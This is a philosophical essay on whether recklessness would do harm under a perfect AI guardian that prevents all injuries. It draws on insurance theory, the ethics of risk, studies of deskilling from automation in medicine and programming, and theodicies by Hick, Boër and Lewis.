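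Some loss could remain if helpers dislike being taken for granted. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's model and concludes that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma, because the helper must also dislike helping somebody who does not reciprocate. In the climbing example, the expense of the rescue was enough to cause trouble, but once rescue is free, the volunteer's displeasure is the only loss left. If that displeasure is a loss of 4 to her, she and the climber are together 1 worse off than if he had been careful, however rich she is.

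An AI guardian might feel no resentment, and then this loss would disappear as well. Its designers could perhaps make sure of that. Other people might still resent watching the guardian repeatedly rescue the same reckless person, but if the rescues took nothing away from them, their resentment would be a strange reason to call for less protection.

ProMarket adds that Buchanan was also concerned with inequality and individual responsibility. A parent who could easily pay off her grown son's debts might refuse because she wants him to learn to manage on his own. Her reason does not depend on how much money she has, but it holds only if something besides harm and expense matters. It is therefore an objection to the fourth premise, not to the premise that help is easy to give.

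### Why insurers leave people partly exposed

Insurers use partial protection to reduce moral hazard, whereas in the argument about the guardian, partial protection is the reason recklessness does damage. These ideas are compatible because insurance compensates people for a loss, while the guardian prevents the loss.

Suppose a house worth $200,000 has a 2% chance of burning down each year, and a $100 wiring inspection cuts this to 1%. The inspection reduces expected losses by $2,000 a year, far more than it costs, but a fully insured owner gains nothing financially by paying for it. If she and her neighbours all skip it, fires become twice as common and everyone's premiums rise by about $2,000 a year to cover the losses.

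A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears herself, gives her a reason to have the inspection. If it is more than $10,000, cutting the chance of a fire by one percentage point saves her, on average, more than the $100 fee. The deductible leaves her with some risk she would rather not have, but it leads to fewer fires.

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, distinguishes between insurers that can observe a customer's care and those that cannot. A deductible is most useful when the insurer can't tell whether a customer has had their wiring inspected. If it could check, it could offer full cover and charge more to anyone who skipped the inspection.

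Health insurers might in principle avoid overuse without a deductible. According to Grignon and colleagues, Arrow's ideal was a contract that paid a fixed sum for each illness at each level of severity. Patients would have full financial protection but still pay the real price of every treatment, so they would have no reason to use care worth less than it cost. Pauly thought no such contract could exist, because health insurance could work only by lowering the price of care. Neither described a policy that stopped people from falling ill.

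Now suppose the owner has no insurance, but a guardian puts out a certain share of fires before they do any damage. She pays for the inspection only if it saves her more than $100.

| Share of fires the guardian stops | Does she have the inspection? | Average fire losses per year | Losses plus inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| 94% | Yes | $120 | $220 |
| 96% | No | $160 | $160 |
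| 100% | No | $0 | $0 |

When the guardian stops every fire, the inspection achieves nothing, so skipping it saves $100 and does no damage. The guardian could make her careful again by letting some houses burn, but she was only being careful to stop houses burning. With full insurance, by contrast, fires still happen and somebody pays for them, so covering only part of the loss can make sense.

Partial cover would become useful again if the guardian's help were expensive. If each fire cost $5,000 to put out, the inspection would save $50 a year in rescues, which is still less than its price. If each fire cost $50,000, the inspection would save $500 a year, and the guardian's owners would have reason to charge people for calling the guardian out. Insurance theory therefore supports making cheap help a condition of the argument, but it does not show that complete prevention is a mistake.

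### Gains from risks that people choose

The fire table also shows that people can be better off even when their fire losses rise. When the guardian improves from stopping 94% of fires to stopping 96%, the owner gives up her inspection, and her average fire losses rise from $120 to $160. But she saves $100 on the inspection, so she is $60 better off overall. Someone who looked only at the fire statistics would think the improvement had backfired.

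This holds more generally for people who understand the risks and bear them themselves. When their protection improves, they could behave as before and be safer. If they choose to take more risks instead, they presumably expect to like that better.

It can hold even when people respond very strongly. In the earlier worked example, a guardian that stopped three-quarters of disasters led people to take eight times as many risks, which doubled total harm from 1 to 2. Suppose that all of this harm fell on the risk-takers and that they took each risk only if they thought it worthwhile. Each small fall in the failure rate, *q*, then saves them a little expected harm on every risk they are already taking. Adding up these savings as *q* falls from 1 to 0.25 gives their net gain:

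Net gain = ∫ *q*^(−1.5) d*q*, from 0.25 to 1, = 2 × (0.25^(−0.5) − 1) = 2

They suffer 1 more unit of harm but gain 3 units of benefit from the extra risks, so they are 2 units better off by their own judgment. Skydivers may be a real example, since faster parachutes made their sport more exciting while the death rate stayed roughly the same.

None of this helps a pedestrian who gets hit by somebody else's faster car. People can also misjudge how safe they are, as they did at the painted crosswalks. And AI companies that respond to safety improvements by racing harder might all prefer that everyone held back, even though each gains by taking more risk than its rivals. In all these cases the extra risk-taking can leave people worse off, but only because somebody might get hurt. A perfect guardian would remove that possibility and leave the enjoyment, the saved time and the money people no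 longer spent on precautions.

Under these premises, recklessness might even be a benefit. If caution has no purpose, a society that stayed careful under a perfect guardian would waste a great deal of time and money.

### Recklessness that harms nobody

People often object to recklessness even when nobody gets hurt, and the law can also condemn it. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws in the US. Under the Code, a person is reckless about a harmful result if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent instead.

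Under the Code, a person commits the offence of recklessly endangering another person by doing something that places or may place someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if no one is injured. Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, is different: courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement, according to *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023). Adar and Perry challenge this rule, under which a pedestrian narrowly missed by a drunk driver usually has no negligence claim, although the state can still prosecute the driver.

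The Code's definition of recklessness depends partly on a person's state of mind, so it matters whether that person knows about the guardian. Suppose a man drives through a crowded crossing at 90 mph. If he knows that a perfect guardian will stop him from hitting anyone, there is no risk for him to disregard, and he is not reckless in the Code's sense. He may still be rude and frighten people.

If the guardian is hidden, however, the man thinks he might kill somebody and drives on anyway. Whether this counts as recklessness in law depends on what "risk" means. There was a serious risk on the evidence available to anyone at the crossing, but none given all the facts. This distinction hardly seems to help him morally, because he acts just as an ordinary reckless driver does, even though the guardian, rather than luck, keeps him from killing anyone. Philosophers of religion meet the same puzzle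 about wrongdoing that harms nobody when they imagine a world that God keeps free of danger.

The worst case is a driver who wrongly believes his guardian is perfect. He isn't consciously disregarding a risk, so he is negligent at most, but people will die. Lawyers would have to decide when such a belief was reasonable, which would probably depend on how the guardian's makers described it.

A near-perfect guardian raises the question of how small a risk has to be before people may ignore it. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith notes that making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet the neighbour has no right against people making toast. An obvious explanation is that people have a right only against fairly high risks, such as the risk in Russian roulette.

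On that view, a man who drove straight at a crowd would not violate anyone's rights if his guardian failed only once in a billion times. But if people did something equally dangerous a billion times a day, about one person would die each day, even though each act would impose no more risk than making toast. Assessing each act separately would miss this harm, so people might still need traffic laws even with a very reliable guardian.

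### Whether a risk is itself a harm

If exposing someone to a risk were itself a way of harming them, the premise about prevention would be harder to satisfy, because the guardian would have to prevent risks as well as injuries. Philosophers disagree about whether people are harmed by "pure" risks, which never lead to an injury and which the people exposed to them never discover. The woman asleep during the game of Russian roulette faces a pure risk, as long as her housemate doesn't tell her.

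In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued that such risks are harmful because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and anyone who imposes one damages that interest. John Oberdiek reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks that people need a range of acceptable options to run their own lives, and that imposing risks on them takes some of these options away. If somebody sets a trap on a path, for example, you lose the option of walking there safely, even if you never go that way or learn about the trap.

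Perry objected to the argument from preferences on the grounds that people can want or not want almost anything. If a risk harms you only because you don't want it, he replied, it does not harm somebody who likes danger or does not care. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can accept this, but raises a different problem. A man who wants snow only so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he never goes skiing. Similarly, Bowen argues, people normally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury, so a risk that leads to no injury has not deprived them of anything they wanted for its own sake. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since defended the view that unwanted risks can harm people.

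Bowen also doubts Oberdiek's account. The sleeping woman isn't choosing between any options, so it is unclear which one her housemate takes away. A baby cannot yet run its own life, but playing Russian roulette with a baby is at least as bad as playing it with her.

Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, tests the idea with a machine that draws one of 20 lottery balls and fires a gun at a man called Adam if it draws number 13. Someone who can predict the draw perfectly knows that number 13 will not come up, and a "rational guardian" of Adam's interests learns of this prediction. She would pay nothing to switch the machine off, because it will not shoot him. But if the risk itself harmed Adam, she should be willing to pay something.

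The best reply comes from Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*. He takes the objective probability of an event to be the judgement of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts. This probability depends on facts about the world, not on what anyone believes. Stefánsson compares it to temperature, since extreme heat can make running unsafe even for someone who has not checked the forecast. If someone really can predict that number 13 will not come up, the probability that the machine will shoot Adam is zero. Rowe's example then contains no risk, so it cannot show that risks are harmless.

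Stefánsson answers Rowe but not Bowen's strongest objection. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of getting an electric shock, another has a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. They seem to have suffered equally. But if the shock does 100 units of harm, and each risk also does harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125.

Finkelstein's answer is that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each person suffers 100 in total. Bowen objects that the same shock then makes the first person only 50 units worse off and the second 75. This may be less strange than he thinks. A lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $100 is worth about $50 before the draw, so winning makes its owner about $50 richer. If the chance is 25%, winning makes the owner about $75 richer. But a losing ticket is worth nothing after the draw, and its owner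 doesn't keep the $50 it was worth before. If risks work the same way, a risk that doesn't lead to injury leaves no harm behind, and Bowen is right about the sleeping woman.

If the guardian is perfect, it doesn't matter whether risk is harmful in itself. If Rowe is right, risks do no harm unless they lead to injuries, which the guardian prevents. If Stefánsson is right, risks can do harm even without injuries, but an ideal reasoner who knew about the guardian would put the probability of injury at zero, so there would be no risk.

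Counting risk itself as a harm at most doubles the total in the harm formula if each risk harms the person exposed to it in proportion to its probability, as in Bowen's illustration. With a failure rate of *q* and a loss of *L*, each person exposed suffers *q* × *L* from the risk and on average another *q* × *L* from the accidents the guardian fails to prevent. If exposure and losses have ceilings, the doubled total still approaches zero as the failure rate does.

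Wrongs that don't depend on harm are a more serious problem for the premise about costs. Adriana Placani argues that deliberately imposing a risk on someone without their consent fails to respect their dignity. Rowe agrees that this can be wrong but points out that the wrong doesn't require any actual risk. If Beth fires what she thinks is a loaded gun at Adam and the cartridge turns out to be a blank, she has still acted as if his life were hers to gamble with. Bowen also concludes that imposing a risk matters morally for some reason other than harm. A hidden guardian that swapped every bullet for a blank would not remove this wrong, and people who felt free to be reckless might commit it all the time.

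If everyone knows about the guardian, most of this wrong disappears too. Beth and Adam would both know that her gun could not hurt him. She might still humiliate him by pointing it at his head, as a bully can with a toy gun. He would be right to object to the cruelty, but she could avoid it without being any more careful.

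## Skill when nothing depends on it

A strong swimmer has several reasons to value her skill, even on a beach with a good lifeguard. She could save herself if he failed to notice she was in trouble. She can swim out to an island she wants to explore. She may also value swimming well for its own sake. A lifeguard who never failed would remove only the first of these reasons.

People who never have to avoid danger get little practice at avoiding it. Their lack of skill is an obvious counterexample to the argument that recklessness would do no harm under a perfect guardian, which assumes that nothing of value besides safety depends on people being careful. How much the lack of skill matters depends on whether people wanted the skill as a backup, as a means to something else or for its own sake.

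If a guardian only prevented disasters, people would still need their skills for things like cooking dinner and writing software. But an AI that could stop every catastrophe could probably do those things too. If people let it, they would no longer need skill to get most of what they want.

### Skills kept in reserve

A skill kept in case the guardian fails is worth roughly the chance of that failure multiplied by the harm the skill would then prevent. If the guardian fails a tenth as often, the skill is worth about a tenth as much, and if the guardian keeps improving, at some point the skill no longer justifies the training.

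Something like this may have happened in surgery. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later they don't need to, because better technology lets them handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's account, and he says many complications, not all, so some patients might still need open surgery.

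People also forget what they don't practise. Suppose they lose half of their ability to cope without the guardian every five years, and that each failure of the guardian restores it completely. The guardian fails *λ* times a year on average, and *δ* is the rate of forgetting, about 0.139 a year for a half-life of five years. The average share of the skill that people still have when the guardian next fails is

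∫₀^∞ *λe*^(−*λt*) × *e*^(−*δt*) d*t* = *λ* / (*λ* + *δ*)

In the table, a failure costs 100 if people have no skill left and nothing if they have all of it.

| How often the guardian fails | Skill left when it fails | Loss per failure | Average loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once a year | 88% | 12 | 12 |
| Once in 10 years | 42% | 58 | 5.8 |
| Once in 100 years | 7% | 93 | 0.93 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.7% | 99 | 0.1 |

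The most reliable guardian leaves people least prepared for its failure. The average loss in the table still falls as the guardian becomes more reliable, because failures become rarer faster than they become worse. Forgetting is therefore no reason to prefer a less reliable guardian, unless people couldn't recover from a single loss of 99.

Drills can keep people ready however rarely the guardian fails. With one drill a year on average, at random times, people would keep about 88% of their skill. The drills would save about 0.81 a year if the guardian failed once a century, but only about 0.09 if it failed once in 1,000 years. Persuading anyone to pay for them would presumably get harder as failures became rarer.

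The example is too optimistic about relearning. Surgeons train for many years and learn from other surgeons. If the last people who could operate without AI had died before the guardian failed, nobody would be left to teach the skill, and one emergency would not bring it back.

### Automation in control rooms and cockpits

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants where people watched an automatic system and took over when it went wrong. An experienced operator could move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice made it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time just watching, an experienced operator might perform like a novice. He would also have to take over when something unusual had happened and he needed more skill than normal.

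Operators also needed to know what the plant had been doing recently. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly took over from a machine had no time for that. Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise automatic plants still had the skills they had learned by running plants by hand, but their successors would never have had the chance to learn them.

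Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. This is compatible with drills being worth less under a more reliable guardian, because she was asking what it takes to keep people ready, not whether their readiness is worth that investment.

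Some skills last better than others without practice. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reported in 2014 that most could still fly well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the computer.

A meta-analysis from the same year combined 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of a task. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine experiments). The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 where the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do, but that figure seems to come from only two experiments.

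Most of these experiments used students who had just learned the task, so they had little long-standing skill to lose. They probably did worse after a breakdown because they had lost track of what the system was doing. The results support Bainbridge's point about sudden takeovers much better than her point about skills fading over the years.

### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried that AI would erode their skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

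Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. They looked only at the 1,443 examinations done without AI and compared the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

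The clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times. Even with AI help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. That gap could be due to chance, but a change in the patients or the workload could also explain it.

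*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the number of adenomas found per examination, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number still fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the relative fall in the detection rate. The study was too small to be confident that this drop wasn't due to chance. It is more reassuring that doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

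Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, their attention lapsed like that of drivers using partial automation, and the lapse might be temporary.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

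| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors should also have improved with practice, which could mask a loss, since on average they did their last examinations well over a year after their first.

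*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling by comparing people's unaided decisions with those they would have made if they had never had AI help. A trainee can therefore get better every year and still count as deskilled, if she is worse than she would have been without AI.

Another study followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in the quality of their examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

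Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which researchers would give a tool to different teams at randomly chosen times, then take it away for short assessments. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this could separate lost skill from changes in patients or effort. It seems more likely than not that experienced doctors keep most of their ability to find polyps after months of using AI, but nobody has tested what happens after decades.

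### Learners who get answers from AI

The evidence is stronger for people who have not yet learned the skill. In an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need to catch an AI's mistakes.

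How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may simply have learned more.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand work to AI but doubts that the experiment shows much else. He points out that it used GPT-4o, an old model, and that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping its code by hand. Excluding those people, the AI users were 25% faster. He also argues that people who learn less from each task may make up for it by doing more tasks. If AI users learned 75% as much per task, they would need to do a third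 more tasks to learn the same amount.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people who had used AI for a series of fraction problems solved 57% of the next three without it, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. Part of that gap arose because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. When they instead chose participants with a test taken before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

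People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Participants received the same pay whatever they scored, and the AI disappeared without warning, so some of them probably didn't want to make the effort to do the work themselves again. That reluctance could still harm their skills in the long run if it made them practise less.

Other results are mixed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and less educated participants did slightly better. But its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so it did not test whether they could do a new one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says the evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large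 scale, partly because data on workplace AI use mostly record what people can already do.

People may learn more if they expect to perform without help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 members of a programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among most members, but not among those linked to teams for two elite contests. Among members who reached one of those contests, those who had shifted further towards this style of practice performed better without AI. The contests may have motivated them to learn, or may just have selected people who already used AI well.

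### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have kept practising for decades since machines surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today a program on a phone could beat any human.

There is no sign that computers have put people off chess. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, although many of those accounts must be inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* explain part of the growth.

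The best players also became stronger. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in 1999, and Magnus Carlsen's reached 2882 in 2014. About ten players were rated 2700 or higher when Deep Blue won, compared with more than 40 in 2014. Ratings depend on results against other players, so they could drift upwards without anyone playing better. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth checked for this by comparing players' moves with those a strong program rated highest, and found little or no inflation between the 1970s and the 2000s.

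Human play in the board game Go seems to have improved because of AI. Shin and colleagues used an AI to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AI overtook the best players in 2016.

Chess and Go players can study with a program, but the rules forbid using one during a game, so they have to understand its moves well enough to find similar ones alone. This gives them an advantage over most people who use AI at work, because most employers have no reason to impose a similar rule.

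Chess also never had a practical use that computers could take over. Riding is a closer comparison. Americans had more than 20 million horses around 1915, mostly for farm work and transport. In 2017 they had about seven million, mostly for recreation, shows and racing. Riding survived, but few people can now plough a field with a team of horses. Hobbyists keep up the parts of a skill they enjoy, and few would probably maintain a sewage plant for fun. A society that relied on hobbyists to preserve the skills it might need again would probably have some dangerous gaps.

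### Games, achievement and purpose

The philosopher Bernard Suits offered an explanation of why people might bother with a skill they do not need. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants her ball in the hole could carry it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no game. On this view, chess players agree not to use a chess program for the same reason.

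Suits then imagined a utopia where machines meet every need. He argued that playing games would be the only thing left worth doing, although many games would look like work. Someone could build a house even though the machines could supply one at once. A scientist could try to solve a problem whose answer was already known, just as people do crosswords without looking up the solutions.

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford offers an explanation of why this effort might be valuable. She argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently brings about some product. A process is difficult if it takes a lot of effort from the person doing it, even if a machine could do the same thing easily. Climbing a mountain on foot can be an achievement even if a helicopter could land on top. The product itself can be worthless, but the effort is valuable because it exercises the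 person's will and reason, which Bradford considers central human capacities.

Bradford's account also explains what people lose by handing work over. The programmers who pasted in the assistant's code got a working program, but they put in little effort and did not understand how it worked. They achieved very little, although their code may have been as good as anyone's.

This account may overvalue pointless difficulty. Digging a garden with a teaspoon takes far more effort than using a spade, but it does not seem more admirable. Bradford can answer that effort is only one source of value and that a worthwhile product adds more. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who shares much of Suits's view of games, argued similarly in 2006 that a difficult activity that also does some independent good has a value that a game lacks. If so, people in a world without needs would lose something, because they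 could not combine hard work with an urgent purpose.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers how much purpose would remain if nothing depended on human skill. He distinguishes losing paid work from a deeper redundancy that also affects leisure. For example, a retired person can still go to the gym to stay healthy, but if a pill worked just as well, she would no longer have that reason to go.

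Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they valued for themselves. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals that only their own effort can meet. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot can't meet that goal by taking a helicopter. Other people can supply such goals too. If your friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, a machine's song won't satisfy her, even if it is better. Traditions might give people similar reasons to act, since a family may want its own members to hold a ceremony.

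### Can a chosen obstacle replace a real need?

The strongest objection to chosen obstacles is that people can drop them whenever they like. A bored golfer can go home without making anyone worse off. A firefighter has a reason to stay even when she doesn't feel like it, because someone may die if she leaves, and inventing a goal doesn't give anyone that kind of reason.

Suits saw the problem himself. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper imagines utopians who decide that life is hardly worth living if everything in it is a game. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those the machines supply, and that old scientific problems need solving again. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, felt something similar after he lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player, there would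 still be an opponent that nobody could defeat.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched it to manual control. The operators apparently wanted to use their skills even when they did not have to. But they were still running a real plant, and it is unclear whether a simulator would have satisfied them.

The best reply is that games create real demands once other people are involved. A goalkeeper who walks off mid-match lets down ten teammates, and no machine can take her place without spoiling the match for them. Her opponents are trying to beat her, and she may lose. A guardian that prevented injuries would change none of this. Much of the purpose people find in ordinary work may also come from colleagues who rely on them, rather than from the thought that somebody would otherwise die.

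Chosen obstacles, such as games, can probably provide most of the value of effort for its own sake, but not all of it. A doctor who saves a life does some good that she could not do by winning a match, but she can do it only because her patient is dying. Few people would bring back smallpox to give doctors more meaningful work. The value that chosen obstacles can't provide is not worth the suffering it depends on.

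Recklessness itself may do little damage to skill. The programmers who learned least had handed their work to AI and were never in danger. Someone who takes more risks because she feels safe may get more practice. Gymnasts learn difficult somersaults over a foam pit, where they can fall repeatedly with little risk of injury. A guardian could make people more skilful in the same way, as long as it let them do the difficult things themselves.

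## Character and responsibility in a world without danger

A gymnast can learn a difficult somersault over a foam pit, but she doesn't need much courage to try it there. If a guardian made the whole world as safe as the pit, people might keep their skills and still become worse people, because they would have no occasion to be brave and little reason to look after one another.

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about how a world without danger would affect character and responsibility. Many believers think God could prevent every harm, so they have to explain why he doesn't. Such an explanation is called a theodicy, and several theodicies claim that people would lose something important under complete protection. That claim could be true whether or not God exists.

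### Hick's world without danger

The best-known theodicy of this kind comes from the British philosopher John Hick. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick*, he argued that God allows suffering so that people can become virtuous. Hick called this "soul-making" and traced the idea to Irenaeus, an early Christian bishop. On this view, God made the world as a place where people could finish becoming good, rather than as a comfortable home for finished creatures.

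Hick (1963), in *Philosophy of Religion*, imagined a world without danger, in which a murderer's bullets would turn to thin air, a falling climber would float to the ground, and "the reckless driver would never meet with disaster". If thieves took a million dollars from a bank, another million would appear in the safe without causing inflation.

Hick thought a world without danger would be the worst of all possible worlds for developing character. Courage would have no point. Nobody would need to work or worry about other people, since idleness could do no harm and other people could not be in trouble. People could not form the ideas of prudence, kindness or generosity. And if an act is wrong only when it harms someone, there would be no wrong acts, and no right acts to contrast with them.

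Hick is probably right that people would lose their prudence, but that may not matter. A man who stops checking his brakes because they cannot fail has not become a worse man. Losing concern for others would be more serious. That loss looks inevitable in Hick's example partly because his world has no needs or difficulties of any kind. But a guardian could prevent every accident and attack and still leave people lonely, bored or disappointed.

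Some other drawbacks come from the miracles rather than the safety. Hick says there could be no science, because gravity would work at some times and not at others. A guardian that caught falling climbers in nets would not interfere with gravity. The American philosopher William Hasker raises a similar worry in *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil* (2020). He accepts that a protected world could still have regularities, but thinks they would be too complicated to learn because they would depend on moral facts as well as physical ones. This seems too pessimistic about simple rules. People already know that lift doors reopen when someone is in the way, and they could learn that cars stop for pedestrians.

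Hasker also doubts that people would have invented agriculture if hunger had never threatened them, and without agriculture there would have been no cities. He may be right about history, but a society that already has farms and cities would not lose them for this reason. He adds that young people, especially young men, take excessive risks because they feel invulnerable, and that in a protected world "they would be right!" He means this as an objection, but if they were right, the risks would no longer be excessive, and the remaining worry would be the sort of people they became.

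### Free choices with harmless results

According to another common theodicy, the free will defence, God permits wrongdoing because freedom is valuable and he cannot make people free while also guaranteeing that they choose well. In 1978 Steven Boër argued that this was irrelevant to the harm people do, because God could let them choose freely and use "coincidence miracles" to block the effects. A poisoner might pick up the wrong bottle, for example, or a gunman's cartridge might be damp. Both would freely try to kill, but fail. Frank Dilley, who replied to Boër in *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (1982), called this the "Boër reform". The reform assumes that the valuable part of freedom is being able to choose, and that being able to succeed adds nothing.

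The usual reply to proposals like Boër's is that people would notice the interventions. If half of all shootings at close range would normally kill, the chance of 20 in a row failing by luck is about one in a million. Once everyone knew that guns never killed anybody, nobody could seriously try to commit murder with one, just as nobody can seriously try to kill by wishing. Hasker makes this point against any policy of blocking every serious harm, because such a policy would remove the choices it was meant to leave free. Blocking only a few murders would keep the policy secret but let the other victims die. Coughlan (1987), in *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy*, also argued that the case for calling the free will defence irrelevant faces a dilemma.

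A guardian could avoid this by also deceiving people about the results. In *Evil for freedom's sake?*, Lewis (1993) imagined God putting each person in a "playpen". Stalin could freely order any atrocity, but no harm would come of it, and he would never find out. His decisions would be just as wicked as the ones he actually made.

David Lewis was an atheist, but he wished the free will defence at least some success and wanted to know what its defenders had to believe. He argued that they cannot value all freedom equally, since choosing a breakfast cereal is free but trivial. Alvin Plantinga had defined significant freedom as the freedom to choose between right and wrong. Lewis thought this definition was too weak, because Christians believe that thoughts can be wicked. God could therefore have given people plenty of significant freedom in Plantinga's sense by leaving their thoughts free and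 rigidly controlling what they did. To explain why God did not put people in such a playpen, a believer has to say that freedom matters more when more depends on it. Stalin's choices, for example, were significant partly because millions of lives depended on them.

Lewis saw that, on this view, if a prisoner in the Gulag, Stalin's system of labour camps, prayed for rescue, God would have to answer that freeing him would make Stalin's choice less significant. Lewis was undecided about whether this was monstrous. He also asked why people should not follow God's example and decline to rescue victims. One answer, which he credited to John Bishop, is that human protection is so unreliable that a wrongdoer's freedom stays significant even when people try to protect victims. But Lewis could not explain why the wrongdoer's freedom seems to carry no weight at all when we decide whether to rescue someone,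 rather than some weight that is outweighed.

We have good reason to doubt that the freedom to do great harm is worth much. When a police officer stops a murder, nobody thinks she has destroyed something valuable but less important than the victim's life. If high stakes made a murderer's freedom more valuable, every improvement in policing would bring a hidden loss, and under Bishop's answer that loss would be largest when protection was nearly perfect.

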